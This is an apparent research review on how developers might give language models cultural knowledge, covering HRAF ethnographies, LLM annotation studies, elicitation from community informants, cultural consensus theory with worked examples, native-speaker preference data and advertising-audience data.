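The Human Relations Area Files (HRAF), an organisation at Yale University, collects ethnographies so that researchers can compare societies. Its online database, eHRAF World Cultures, held roughly 750,000 pages from 6,500 documents on 330 societies in 2021, according to *iKLEWS*, a description of HRAF's text-mining project.

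HRAF's analysts read the documents and label each paragraph with subjects from a list of more than 700. Fischer and Ember, in *Big Data and Research Opportunities Using HRAF Databases*, give the example of a search for "Dwellings", subject 342, which finds passages on Navajo hogans even if the ethnographer never used the word "house". "Household" fits the man's question better, since it covers who belongs to a family unit and whether its members share a building. A search for it in 2017 returned almost 40,000 paragraphs.

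After finding the relevant passages, researchers sometimes have to read for a week per society to rate how strictly it enforces its norms. Fischer and Ember also say that the cost of indexing by hand has kept HRAF from adding much of the existing ethnography.

Licences limit what developers can do with the collection. ConCan's *eHRAF 2024 License & Amendments* sets out the 2026 terms for a Canadian library consortium. Members may place parts of the material in teaching and research systems on a secure network, but not for sale or other commercial purposes, and access ends with the subscription. A company could hardly rely on such terms to train a commercial chatbot. HRAF has planned an interface that would let researchers mine the texts by program, but permission to analyse a text doesn't necessarily include permission to release a model trained on it.

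### Giving ethnographies to a model as text

The most direct way to use ethnographies would be to fine-tune a model on them, but no published study appears to have done this and measured the effect. It is therefore unknown whether ethnographies would make a model's advice suit a community better than survey answers or forum posts do.

A developer could also leave the model unchanged and have a program fetch relevant passages for it to read before it answers, a technique known as retrieval. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025) comes closest to this. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) For each small-scale society, a program collects web pages, cuts them into overlapping pieces of 2,000 words, and ranks the pieces by similarity to the query. A language model then writes a cultural profile from the best matches. According to the paper, retrieval should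 make invented facts much less likely, which is plausible. But the open web may have mostly encyclopedia entries and travel writing on a small society, so a profile could contain no invented facts and still lack detail.

In *Ethnographic Models*, Michael Fischer of HRAF gave Gemini 2.5 and the much smaller Gemma 3 (4B) the ethnographic passages from eHRAF on marriage among the Cayapa of Ecuador, and asked what people must do, what they may do, and what follows when someone breaks a rule. Gemini attached paragraph numbers to its inferences, so readers can check them. One inference was that a mother may resist a match because she thinks her daughter is too young. Fischer then had the models turn such inferences into rules for a simulation, each stating a condition and the obligation or permission that follows from it.

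A set of rules like this can record exceptions that a five-point scale leaves out. But Fischer presents the exercise as first steps and does not measure how many inferences were right. He estimates that a model quickly gets a researcher about 90% of the way, but that the remaining 10% takes months or years, if it can be done at all.

### Turning rituals into labels

Training usually needs short, uniform examples, but ethnographies are long and uneven. Developers might therefore want to extract labelled facts from them, as cross-cultural researchers have long done by hand. *A step-by-step method for cultural annotation by LLMs* (Dubourg, Thouzeau and Baumard, 2024) proposes using GPT models for this work, and suggests descriptions of non-industrial societies as one of the materials to annotate.

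In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven models could label 121 features in 567 eHRAF excerpts describing rituals in 73 cultures. The excerpts had a median length of 653 words. The models were DeepSeek V3.1, GPT-OSS 120B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Nano, Perplexity Sonar, Llama 3.2 Instruct (3B) and Qwen 3 Instruct (4B).

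An expert had already coded 115 of the features, such as whether the ritual was a funeral or involved dancing. DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-OSS 120B matched the expert's coding best, both reaching an average F1 of 0.41 when the researchers ran each prompt ten times and kept the most common answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.39 and GPT-5 Nano 0.37, while the two smallest models scored below 0.25. The best models did fairly well on a ritual's purpose and on movement, with F1 above 0.60. Scores were below 0.30 on features that call for interpretation, such as psychological discomfort or emotional arousal.

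The other six features concern people acting in unison, for instance singing or marching together. Here two people coded each ritual separately and then settled their differences, so the study could also measure how far humans agree. It used Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

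The coders gave the same answer 89% of the time, but the average kappa was only 0.57. Most features are absent from most rituals, so two coders who often write "absent" will agree on many answers without reading closely. The two averages imply chance agreement of about 74%.

The models struggled with features on which the human coders disagreed, and some of those texts may not contain enough information to decide. But the models also did worse than people on easy features. For singing in unison, the human kappa was 0.92, while the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an F1 of 0.75. On a yes-or-no feature, F1 can never be lower than kappa for the same pair of codings, so the two humans' F1 against each other would have been at least 0.92. This difference between the measures also weakens the finding that some models slightly exceeded the human kappa on the hardest features.

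Labels with an F1 of 0.41 would make poor training data. If a model makes as many false reports as misses, the expert did not find 59 of every 100 features it reports, and it misses 59 of every 100 that the expert found. Polling several models is unlikely to help much, since their average agreement with one another was a kappa of 0.23. Most models tended to report features that were not there, whereas human coders tended to overlook features. Longer excerpts helped the models slightly in finding features that were present but made false reports much more likely, so some of the worst labels would come from the longest excerpts.

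Goodall and colleagues did not fine-tune any model or give it a codebook with worked examples, and both might help. Much stronger models have appeared since. Also, some apparent errors may be defensible interpretations, because a single expert coded nearly all of the larger set.

Syme, Motos and Placek (2026), in *Generating units of cultural analysis with large language models*, had far more success with an older model, GPT-4. They used it to code ritual fasting in 56 HRAF societies with yes-or-no variables, such as sexual abstinence. On well-defined variables, GPT-4 matched or exceeded the human coders, and it found things the coders had systematically missed. The team used the disagreements between GPT-4 and the coders to sharpen the definitions. Careful definitions may therefore matter as much as the choice of model. Solís Arce (2025), in *Ethnographic Perspectives*, describes a similar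 but larger project that uses retrieval to code ethnographies from eHRAF and other libraries, with people checking the results.

Developers can probably get usable labels if they keep to plain, well-defined features and have people check them. But these labels leave out what an act means to the people involved, which is the reason for using ethnography. Schmer-Galunder recalls Marcel Mauss's work on gifts, in which the delay before a return gift is part of its meaning, because an immediate return would turn the gift into a payment. Coders could agree perfectly that a gift "was returned" and so give the same label to a friend who waited for the right occasion and one who gave something back immediately. Adding a variable for the delay would fix that case, but developers would know to add it only because an ethnographer had already explained why the delay matters.

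### Could models write thick descriptions?

Kommers and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the loss of meaning in labels. They argue that institutions rely on numbers because, until recently, only trained people could write and compare thick descriptions, and there were too few such people. For example, a hospital exists to support health in a broad sense but manages itself by length of stay and readmissions. Language models can process large amounts of prose, so they could be used alongside human experts as "cultural critics at scale".

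The paper's most concrete suggestion is to automate qualitative coding. A researcher studying distress on social media, for example, might write a paragraph on how people punctuate when they are enraged, then score each post from 0 to 3 for that behaviour. Writing such a scheme takes expertise, and each study needs a new one. Kommers and colleagues would have a model write and apply a scheme for each situation, while professional coders code a sample of the same material as a check. This method still produces scores, but researchers would not have to fit every case into the same categories.

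*Meaning Is Not A Metric* is a position paper with no experiment, and it concerns what institutions can record about people and only indirectly how a chatbot should treat them. Goodall and colleagues' results count against trying this soon, since the models were weakest where the task called for interpretation. The results are not conclusive, because the test allowed one correct answer per feature, while Kommers and colleagues hold that an act can have several valid meanings. If two models' interpretations of a ritual differ, both may be valid or both may be wrong. People who know the ritual would have to judge, which is roughly the idea behind the "thick evaluations" that Qadri and colleagues have proposed for AI and minority cultures.

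Kommers and colleagues list several risks of their plan. If it works, a state could use it to examine many people's private lives. It could also fail by leaving a single standard in place and making it harder to notice under richer prose. Sarvam-M's phrase about "spices that tell a story" is a small example of this failure.

However good a model is, it depends on what somebody recorded about events it did not observe. If the notes don't mention who was watching when someone's eyelid closed, the model can't determine whether the movement was a wink.

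### Old accounts by outsiders

UBC Library describes eHRAF as covering mostly pre-industrial cultures, along with immigrant groups in North America, so it probably includes few families like those living in Lagos or Shanghai today. Many of the accounts are also old. Malinowski's most famous subject was the Kula, in which Trobriand Islanders exchanged necklaces and armbands to gain standing, and Kommers and colleagues describe this exchange as now largely defunct. Models already have trouble telling past attitudes from present ones, and training them on undated ethnographies would make this worse.

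Outsiders wrote most ethnographic texts, some for official purposes. Schmer-Galunder says that anthropologists developed their most influential concepts largely in the service of colonial administration, by sorting peoples into types and describing their customs in terms foreign officials could use. An index of ethnographic texts can also carry such assumptions. Fischer and Ember report that HRAF's original classification grouped Muslim cultures together as "Middle East", although many of them were in sub-Saharan Africa. They add that the staff later replaced this classification with regions based more on geography. A model trained on the old headings would have learned a mistake that was not in the underlying texts.

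Schmer-Galunder still thinks anthropology is useful to people who build AI, because anthropologists have spent most of a century examining these failures. Old accounts are also easier to defend when almost nothing else exists. An ethnography from 1950 may be the most detailed description available of a small community whose members publish little online, and a developer can label it with its date and author.

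Problems with consent are harder to fix. People who let an ethnographer into their homes decades ago could not have agreed to training a chatbot on accounts of their family quarrels, and many of them have since died. A database licence protects those who hold rights in the text, who are rarely the people described in it. Schmer-Galunder proposes giving communities authority over how others interpret them, which could mean letting their present members correct an old account or keep it out of the training data.

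### Borrowing the method

A developer can also use the ethnographer's way of working without the archive. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* made an early attempt in 2024 with "anthropological prompting". It had four models, GPT-3.5 and three with 13 billion parameters, answer World Values Survey questions as particular Egyptians and Americans. The anthropological prompt told the model to think as if it had taken part in fieldwork, explained the difference between insider and outsider views of a culture, and noted that relationships and personal experience shape what people think.

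Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, later used this prompt as a baseline for their own method. The table gives F1 scores as percentages, first for the plain model and then with the anthropological prompt. The middle column averages two labelling tasks per language, such as detecting hate speech or spam, and the last column covers CulturalBench's true-or-false questions about a country.

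| Language or country | Labelling texts (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | CulturalBench (Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31.0 → 56.3 | – |
| Bengali | 48.2 → 49.3 | – |
| Chinese / China | 30.0 → 27.6 | 36.1 → 25.0 |
| Germany | – | 30.3 → 20.0 |
| South Korea | – | 38.3 → 40.0 |
| Spanish / Spain | 48.4 → 52.6 | 58.3 → 45.0 |
| Turkish / Turkey | 44.1 → 57.4 | 47.8 → 27.8 |

The prompt contains no facts about Turkey, so it was unlikely to help with questions about Turkish life, but the size of the drop is surprising. The gains in labelling are hard to attribute to anthropology, since spam detection also improved in both Chinese and Turkish. Each kind of test used a different model, which may also explain the contrast. In any case, telling a model to reason like someone who has done fieldwork does not give it any observations from fieldwork.

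Ethnography could add those observations to new data. Someone collecting examples could record who did what to whom, who else was present, how the people involved explained it, and whom they would have excused. CultureBank has fields for some of this, but its entries come from strangers' comments. Kommers and colleagues recommend combining accounts in people's own terms with an analyst's view from a distance, without ranking one above the other. Collecting new data this way would let researchers ask for consent and include cities, though most budgets couldn't cover a year or more of fieldwork in every community.

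A shorter stay could still improve a questionnaire. Once an ethnographer has noticed that neighbours excuse a son who works abroad, a survey team can ask 1,500 people whether they would, so that the developer learns how widely people accept this exception. Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, can then help show whether the answers reflect one shared rule or several.

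## How can cultural knowledge be elicited from experts and community members?

A developer who can't send an ethnographer to live in a community can still question its members. Elicitation means drawing out knowledge or judgements from selected people by a planned procedure. Survey teams pick respondents at random to learn how opinions are spread through a population, but someone eliciting knowledge looks for people who probably know the answer, so the result depends heavily on who they choose.

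### Scholars, ordinary members and specialists

Chakraborty and colleagues distinguish three groups: crowdworkers, who supply general judgement; native speakers or cultural experts; and experts in a field such as law or archaeology. The second group combines people who can advise on different things. A scholar of Indian families can compare regions and explain how a custom has changed, but her fieldwork may be twenty years old and she may never have lived with a mother-in-law. A woman in Chennai who lives with hers knows which remarks at dinner would cause offence, but she can't say how typical her household is, and her husband might describe it differently.

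Specialists within a culture know one part of it well. A cleric can explain what a religion requires of sons, and a cook can explain why a dish suits a wedding but not a funeral. But the cleric's account of a duty is not evidence that families fulfil it.

Knowledge also varies among people with no special role. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) describes a study of the Aguaruna, who grow many varieties of manioc. The anthropologist James Boster led people through gardens and asked them to name each plant. Women knew more than men, and women from the same family and residential group had the most similar knowledge. A researcher who asked only the men would have recorded less of what the Aguaruna know about manioc.

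*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) tested how much native speakers can answer without help by asking Chinese, Arab and Japanese annotators whether they knew the answers to questions about their own culture. The team also searched Google for each question, had GPT-4o score the top ten pages from 1 to 10, and kept the best score. The table gives the share of questions the annotators said they could answer, followed by the average web score.

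| Type of question | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | 96% / 2.7 | 100% / 2.3 | 87% / 2.6 |
| Everyday common sense | 100% / 2.9 | 90% / 3.0 | 93% / 3.0 |
| Opinions about cultural things | 53% / 4.5 | 90% / 3.1 | 87% / 2.8 |
| Facts about cultural things | 50% / 5.6 | 70% / 5.9 | 17% / 3.4 |
| Language, proverbs and slang | 56% / 6.5 | 20% / 7.2 | 23% / 3.0 |

In Chinese and Arabic, the annotators did best on norms and everyday life, where the web pages did worst. For proverbs, a specialist or a reference book would often be a better source than an ordinary local person. The contrast between annotators and web pages may be somewhat exaggerated, because native speakers wrote many of the questions on norms and presumably chose things they knew. A web page can also reflect a norm without directly answering a question about it. DeepSeek-V3 already scored above 9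 on the Chinese questions about norms and everyday life, so models don't always lack the knowledge that local people can most easily supply.

### From free lists to ratings

In free listing, a researcher asks each person to name everything in a category, such as every good reason a son might have for not taking in his mother. Reasons that many people mention early are probably the most familiar. Because the informants produce the list, it can include reasons the researcher would not have thought of. The researcher can then ask in interviews why working abroad excuses a son but living two streets away doesn't. Interviews take time, and the interviewer's questions can steer the answers.

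Games can help elicit knowledge that people can't always state on request. *DOSA* (2024), a dataset about social artifacts from Indian regional subcultures, combines surveys with a modified version of Taboo. The researchers chose the game to collect implicit knowledge that people would find hard to put into formal writing. In ordinary Taboo, a player describes a word without using the most obvious related words, and the others try to guess it. Earlier games of this kind restricted clues to templates, but the researchers let players use natural speech. If another member of the community guesses correctly from a clue about, say, when people use an object, the two probably share that knowledge.

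Informants can also write material themselves. Yao and colleagues collected more than 20,000 principles by having participants choose a topic, complete templates such as what people "should avoid" with three to five principles, and rank these by importance. Guo and colleagues had international students from the three cultures write 646 questions about norms and everyday life, using posts about culture shock as inspiration. Living abroad may have helped the students notice things they used to take for granted, but this method, like CultureBank's, still favours habits that look unusual from outside.

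Correcting existing statements is usually faster than writing new ones. One existing dataset contains the claim that people in China commonly drink soup after the main dish, which Guo and colleagues considered inaccurate or overgeneralised. A native speaker can delete that claim in seconds. But correction can leave gaps, because someone who corrects a model's list of funeral customs may not notice that it omits the most important one.

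Rating model responses takes even less effort and produces preference data directly. But as Yao and colleagues point out, raters can only pick the best of the responses they are given. If every response tells the man to discuss "boundaries" with his mother, raters cannot show that a good adviser would have spoken to his elder brother first. Raters may also choose a response for its helpfulness rather than its values.

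### How can researchers find the shared answer when informants disagree?

Informants sometimes contradict each other, and an outside researcher has no answer key. Professional observers disagree too. In a 1983 book, Derek Freeman disputed Margaret Mead's work in Samoa. Romney and colleagues mention that dispute as a reason for developing cultural consensus theory, which infers shared answers, and each informant's knowledge of them, from patterns of agreement. Its premise is that people who know a subject tend to give the same answers, while people who are guessing agree only by chance. Tennis players, for example, should agree about tennis more than non-players do.

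Each informant has a competence D, which is the probability that she knows the answer to a question. If she doesn't know it, she guesses, and on a yes-or-no question she will be right half the time. Her total chance of being right is therefore

D + (1 − D)/2.

Two informants give the same answer if both know it, if one knows it and the other guesses correctly, or if both guess the same way. Adding up these cases gives the expected share of matching answers, m:

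m = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/2, so D₁D₂ = 2m − 1.

One pair of informants gives one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough to find either informant's competence. Three informants form three pairs, so there are three equations for three unknowns, and all three competences can be found. For example, three women from one neighbourhood, A, B and C, might answer a long list of yes-or-no questions about how families there treat their parents.

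| Pair | Share of matching answers (m) | Corrected for guessing (2m − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| A and C | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| B and C | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Each corrected figure is the product of two people's competences, so the researcher can work out all three competences without knowing the correct answers. Multiplying A's two figures and dividing by the third gives A's competence squared: 0.72 × 0.54 ÷ 0.48 = 0.81. Her competence is therefore 0.9, B's is 0.72 ÷ 0.9 = 0.8, and C's is 0.54 ÷ 0.9 = 0.6.

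One of the questions is whether neighbours would excuse a son who works abroad. A says yes, while B and C say no. Including lucky guesses, the three are right 95%, 90% and 80% of the time, so the probability of this pattern is

- 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.019 if the shared answer is yes, and
- 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.036 if it is no.

The odds of "yes" to "no" are 19 to 36, so if both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, "no" now has a probability of about 65%. A majority vote would also give "no", but the two methods can disagree. If B had been no more competent than C, the odds would have been 19 to 16 in favour of "yes", because the one good informant would have outweighed the other two.

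Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The competences they inferred from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores, and the inferred answers were right on all questions but one, where most of the students wrongly thought that the star of *Spartacus* was Burton. The method recovers what a group believes, even when the belief is false. This is a weakness in a quiz, but it is useful for a chatbot that advises someone on what the neighbours will think, because the advice has to account for the neighbours' mistaken beliefs too.

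A small number of informants can be enough. Nine informants with an average competence of 0.7 have at least a 95% chance of settling a yes-or-no question correctly at 99% confidence. If average competence is 0.5, reaching the same standard takes 23 informants.

The two main assumptions behind these numbers are that all the informants draw on a single shared set of answers and that they answer independently. Two sisters who discuss the questions count for little more than one informant, as do two annotators who look up their answers with the same chatbot. The theory also treats all questions as equally difficult, but fairly large departures from this assumption did little harm in simulations.

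### What happens when a community is divided?

Researchers can check whether informants share a set of answers. If informants differ only in how much they know, a single pattern should account for most of their agreement. In an urban setting in Guatemala, 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious, and 23 sorted them by whether they needed hot or cold remedies. For contagion, the largest pattern accounted for 69% of the variation and the next for 8%. For remedies, the two largest accounted for 23% and 20%, and the answers of 11 of the 23 people ran counter to the main pattern. The other 12 didn't share a view either. Romney and colleagues concluded that the informants had no common beliefs about which diseases need hot or cold medicine. A developer who had asked only one respected healer might have received a confident answer and trained a model on it without discovering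 this disagreement.

Smaller divisions can pass this check. Suppose ten villagers answer 40 questions, and eight of them give identical answers. The other two also agree with each other but differ from the eight on ten questions, all about what daughters owe their parents. Each of the two matches each of the eight on 75% of the questions, or 0.5 after correction. One pattern still dominates, so the data appear to fit, and the calculation gives the eight a competence near 1 and the two about 0.55. The researcher would then mistake a consistent minority view for ignorance and give it less weight.

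*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) extends cultural consensus theory to allow several sets of answers. For example, some people see face tattoos as taboo and others as stylish, and neither group is wrong about its own norm. The extended version also handles data with many gaps. The original theory treats every question separately, so answers about one food can't be used to estimate answers about a similar food. The extended version can do this because it uses a neural network's numerical descriptions of the items to relate them to each other.

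*Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2024) applied a related model to 62 survey questions about AI, which 2,105 American adults answered in 2021. The model sorted the respondents into four groups of 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. The third group was consistently more negative than the others, and the fourth more positive. A single consensus would mainly have reflected the largest group, which makes up 58% of the sample. But the model puts each person in exactly one group, so it can't represent someone who sides with one group on jobs and another on privacy. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) also applied consensus theory to language models' own answers.

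### Large collections and official texts

Some projects elicit material from far more people than consensus theory requires. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection of instructions for models with human-written answers. According to *Aya Model* (2024), 2,997 people from 110 countries produced 204,000 examples in 65 languages over a year. Fluent speakers wrote new examples or revised existing ones.

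Native speakers won't necessarily write about their culture unless asked. Guo and colleagues searched parts of the Aya collection by hand for cultural questions. They kept 27% of the Chinese examples, 18% of the Japanese and only 3% of the Arabic, and dropped questions such as how many hearts an octopus has. Sahu and colleagues found a far higher share by automatic tagging, but the two projects covered different samples and may have defined "cultural" differently.

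*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) focuses on values and cross-cultural controversies, where people are likely to disagree. Its 1,500 crowdworkers, who include samples matched to the British and American censuses, described their backgrounds and the behaviour they wanted from a model before they rated any responses. The researchers deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes a response good. They linked each rating to the participant's pseudonymous profile, so a developer can examine whose preferences a model would learn. Because all the participants speak English, the dataset is a weaker guide to places where most people don't.

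For *CIVICS* (2024), the researchers acted as the experts, selecting value-laden statements in their native languages from documents by governments and other official bodies. Each statement therefore has a clear origin, but official positions may differ from what community members think, and a few researchers decided which statements to include. They used the statements to test models, measuring the probabilities that models gave to them and examining the models' open-ended responses, so the paper does not show whether training on the statements improves models.

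### How much did native speakers' ratings help?

Guo and colleagues did measure such gains. Two Chinese, two Arabic and five Japanese speakers prepared 3,490 questions and rated about 31,700 responses, nearly all from nine language models, from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. Nine other speakers rated samples of the same material, and their ratings agreed closely with the originals (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 to 0.92). The researchers then trained four models to prefer the best-rated response to each question over the worst. GPT-4o scored the trained models' answers to 450 held-back questions against human reference answers.

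| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 6.5 → 6.9 | 5.3 → 5.8 | 5.1 → 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3 → 7.6 | 4.6 → 5.1 | 3.8 → 4.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8 → 4.9 | 3.3 → 3.9 | 2.6 → 3.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.5 → 3.6 | 2.1 → 2.4 | 2.3 → 2.3 |

Most of these gains are modest. The same small team wrote the training and test questions, so the models may partly have learned that team's preferences. This probably does not explain all of the gains, because most models also improved on two outside tests of cultural knowledge, BLEnD and INCLUDE, though not on the Arabic part of INCLUDE.

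Some of the improvement didn't require cultural raters. Guo and colleagues also trained the models on about 2,000 Arabic pairs translated from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. This produced between about 40% and all of the Arabic gain in the table, depending on the model. The native speakers' ratings had a clearer advantage in Chinese, where the translated pairs made Gemma and Mistral worse and gave Llama only a third of the gain.

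The ratings also improved performance much less than additional Japanese text did. Llama3.1-8B scored 5.7 on the Japanese questions after further pretraining and instruction training in Japanese, compared with 3.1 after training on the ratings alone. Training the Japanese version on the ratings as well raised its score to 6.0. Guo and colleagues conclude that a model needs basic knowledge of a culture before it can benefit much from preferences. That seems right, because a model learns little about what a good answer would contain from a preference between two poor ones.

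### When do a few informants beat a large sample?

A small panel would be enough to learn what people in China think about the duty of care, but not what people in Germany think. With 98% agreement in China, nine people drawn at random would all agree about 85% of the time, and hundreds more interviews would hardly change the conclusion. Germans were split, so a random sample of nine would have a margin of error of about 33 percentage points and could easily suggest that few Germans accept the duty or that a large majority do.

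A few knowledgeable people can do better than a large sample when most people don't know the answer. The Japanese annotators in Guo and colleagues' study could answer only 17% of the factual questions about cultural things, so a poll on those questions would mostly collect guesses. If many people share the same misconception, a larger poll would only make the researchers more confident in it, as with the students and *Spartacus*.

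Experts can't settle questions about contested values, because these questions have no single shared answer. Romney and colleagues say their model does not apply to personal preferences. A scholar of Germany can explain why some Germans reject the duty of care, but only a large sample can show how many do. Similarly, two Chinese raters may be enough to catch a mistake about soup, but they are too few to represent Chinese opinion on whether a son may refuse his mother.

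### Pay, ownership and refusal

Because human-written data is expensive, developers tend to recruit small panels of people who are easy to reach. Guo and colleagues' question writers were students abroad, and Yao and colleagues' participants had to know something about language models. A student abroad may describe her grandmother's village well, but someone who lives there would be more likely to notice mistakes.

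Pay affects both who takes part and how carefully they answer. Paying for each item rewards speed and may tempt people to let a chatbot write their answers. Unpaid projects depend on people with free time. Paying for time avoids some of these problems but makes each answer more expensive, especially if the informant is a lawyer or a cleric. Projects can also reward informants with credit, and linguists sometimes name theirs as consultants or co-authors. Singh and colleagues' paper has 33 authors, while nearly 3,000 people contributed to the data.

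*DOSA* draws on the principle that people affected by a technology should help design and evaluate it. Contributing an answer gives them much less control. Contributors can't realistically recall a public dataset, and deleting an entry from it doesn't remove what a model has already learned. Detailed profiles like those in PRISM help researchers see whose views they have collected, but in a small community, a person's age, job and religion might be enough to identify them.

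A community may also want to keep some knowledge out of a model, such as a healer's remedies or the words of a ceremony that only initiated members may hear. If a developer pays only for completed answers, people lose money by refusing. Paying for the whole session would remove that pressure. The developer could then record "we don't tell outsiders this" as an answer, since a chatbot that serves the community needs to follow that rule too.

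## What do behaviour records and word associations add?

Behaviour records can show what informants are unable or unwilling to say. A man may tell an interviewer that he looks after his widowed mother, while his bank statements show that he has sent her no money for a year. Unlike his answer, the statements aren't affected by a wish to impress the researcher or by how he understands a word like "duty". Companies also collect such records all the time, whereas survey teams struggle to find respondents. Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues report in *Align Via Actions* that Pew's response rates fell from 43% in the 1990s to below 4% in 2024.

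Word associations are the first words that a cue such as "red" brings to mind. People give these words to a researcher, but they state no opinion and have little time to consider how their answers look.

### Learning from who sees an advertisement

*ALPHA* (2026), the later version of the same team's paper, presents ALPHA50M, a training set built from 1,474,367 advertisements by 122,636 advertisers. The advertisements come from Meta's public Ad Library, which lists each one's text, dates and approximate cost. The library also gives the share of each advertisement's impressions (appearances on someone's screen) in each American state, age group and gender.

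Large groups receive more impressions of almost everything, so the researchers adjust the figures with the 2020 US census. In effect, they divide a group's share of the impressions by its share of the population. California received 16% of the impressions of an advertisement for Adobe Illustrator and has about 12% of the population, which gives a ratio of about 1.3. After the adjustment, smaller states such as Utah and Oregon also ranked high. The researchers treat this ranking as a measure of interest and use it in four training tasks:

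- writing an advertisement for a given audience from keywords, a budget and dates
- predicting which gender, age group or state an advertisement suits best
- rewriting an advertisement that did well with one audience for another
- turning a weaker advertisement into one that had a larger budget or reached more of the same audience.

One prompt in *Align Via Actions* contains a DoorDash advertisement for a sushi restaurant in Miami that did poorly with people aged 25 to 34, and asks for a version that suits their preferences and "cultural nuances". The correct answer is the same offer for a different restaurant in San Francisco. Nothing in the pair shows what people of that age like. DoorDash may have aimed the second advertisement at a younger audience.

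### Do similar audiences hold similar opinions?

To justify using advertisements as evidence of opinion, Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared pairs of groups. For each pair, they calculated how similarly the two groups ranked across all the advertisements and how similar their answers were in Pew surveys. The two similarities correlated at 0.87 for pairs of regions and 0.65 for pairs of age-gender groups, so groups that see similar advertisements tend to give similar answers.

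The higher figure, which the earlier version put at 0.83, may rest on very few cases. That version shows survey opinions for only four regions (Northeast, Midwest, South and West), which form just six pairs. The correlation also shows only that two groups resemble each other in both opinions and advertisements, not which opinion goes with which advertisement.

A more basic difficulty is that an impression records only that someone was shown an advertisement, which requires no action from the viewer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues say that population, interest and the advertiser's targeting all affect who sees an advertisement, but they adjust only for population. If a campaign group shows its advertisements about abortion mainly in Oregon because polls have found support there, the advertising data will agree with the polls even though nobody in Oregon has acted. This could happen often, because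 Meta's public access covers advertisements on social issues.

The platform also influences who sees each advertisement. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) showed that Facebook can deliver advertisements unevenly even when the advertiser's targeting is neutral, and it found skews by gender and race for real job and housing advertisements. Both the budget and the content contributed. For example, if other companies pay more to reach young women, a low-budget advertisement will reach fewer of them, however interested they are. Facebook also predicts which groups will find an advertisement relevant. Those predictions presumably draw on people's past behaviour, so ALPHA50M probably contains some indirect evidence of behaviour. But that evidence is mixed with the assumptions that advertisers and the platform make about each group, and a model cannot separate the two.

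### Can American advertisements teach a model about India?

The team trained four Llama chat models on the data and tested them on questions unlike those in the training tasks. One test, GlobalOpinionQA, measures how similar a model's answers are to survey answers from around the world. Another, CultureNLI, measures whether a model agrees with American or Indian annotators about what follows from a sentence describing social behaviour.

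| Model | GlobalOpinionQA | CultureNLI, American | CultureNLI, Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 83.6 → 86.7 | 39.2 → 47.1 | 39.5 → 43.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-chat | 87.0 → 88.3 | 39.2 → 42.1 | 39.5 → 43.4 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 84.0 → 87.3 | 60.1 → 62.3 | 61.7 → 66.4 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 83.6 → 86.3 | 69.7 → 73.9 | 68.9 → 73.7 |

Every score rose, but in three of the four models the Indian score rose more than the American one. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that American online audiences are diverse enough for their data to contain information about other cultures. A general improvement from the training is at least as likely an explanation. The training data included ordinary chatbot conversations as well as advertisements, and Vicuna-13B, a Llama model trained on such conversations without the advertisements, scored 87.0 on GlobalOpinionQA, almost as high as the 13B model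 in the table. Vicuna did much worse on CultureNLI, though, so the conversations can't account for all the gains.

On CultureBank, only the smallest model improved by more than about one point. Its score on the Reddit descriptions rose from 85.9 to 92.4. However, the paper lists the same two CultureBank scores, to two decimal places, for this model and the untrained base version of Llama-3-8B, so the gain may be a copying error.

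The results on American opinion are somewhat firmer. All four models also improved, by 0.2 to 1.8 points, on Pew surveys from March to August 2023, which the Llama-2 models could not have memorised in pretraining.

An experiment in *Align Via Actions* partly tests whether the audience data caused such gains. The researchers trained a model on data from three of the four regions at a time, always with 7.5 million examples, and measured its fit to opinion in each region. The table gives the loss of fit, in points, compared with training on all four.

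| Region left out | Northeast | Midwest | West | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 4.46 | 4.51 | 4.58 | 4.90 |
| Midwest | 2.88 | 2.92 | 2.99 | 3.24 |
| South | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.79 | 1.95 |
| Northeast | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Whichever region's advertisements were left out, the fit fell most in the South, though the differences between regions were small. If a region's advertisements taught the model that region's opinions, the fit should have fallen most in the region left out. The western data evidently helped, but slightly more with Southern opinion than with Western. A stronger test would shuffle the audiences among the advertisements before training. If the scores still rose, the model must have been learning from the text of the advertisements or from the added conversations.

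Bhattacharyya and colleagues plan to collect 500 million advertisements from more than 50 countries in 20 languages. The data would no longer be limited to American audiences and English text, but the platform and the advertisers would still decide who sees each advertisement.

### What comes to mind first

Psychologists have used word associations for over a century. Participants give the first word that a cue brings to mind and may add a second and third, and researchers count how often each response occurs (*From Word to World*, 2025). *ALIGN* (Liu, Manandhar Shrestha and Huang, 2026) gives these examples from Americans and people in mainland China, with the Chinese answers translated.

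| Cue | American responses | Chinese responses |
|---|---|---|
| red | danger, stop, anger | happiness, celebration, luck |
| country | nation, state, America, farm | China, people, flag, wealthy and powerful |

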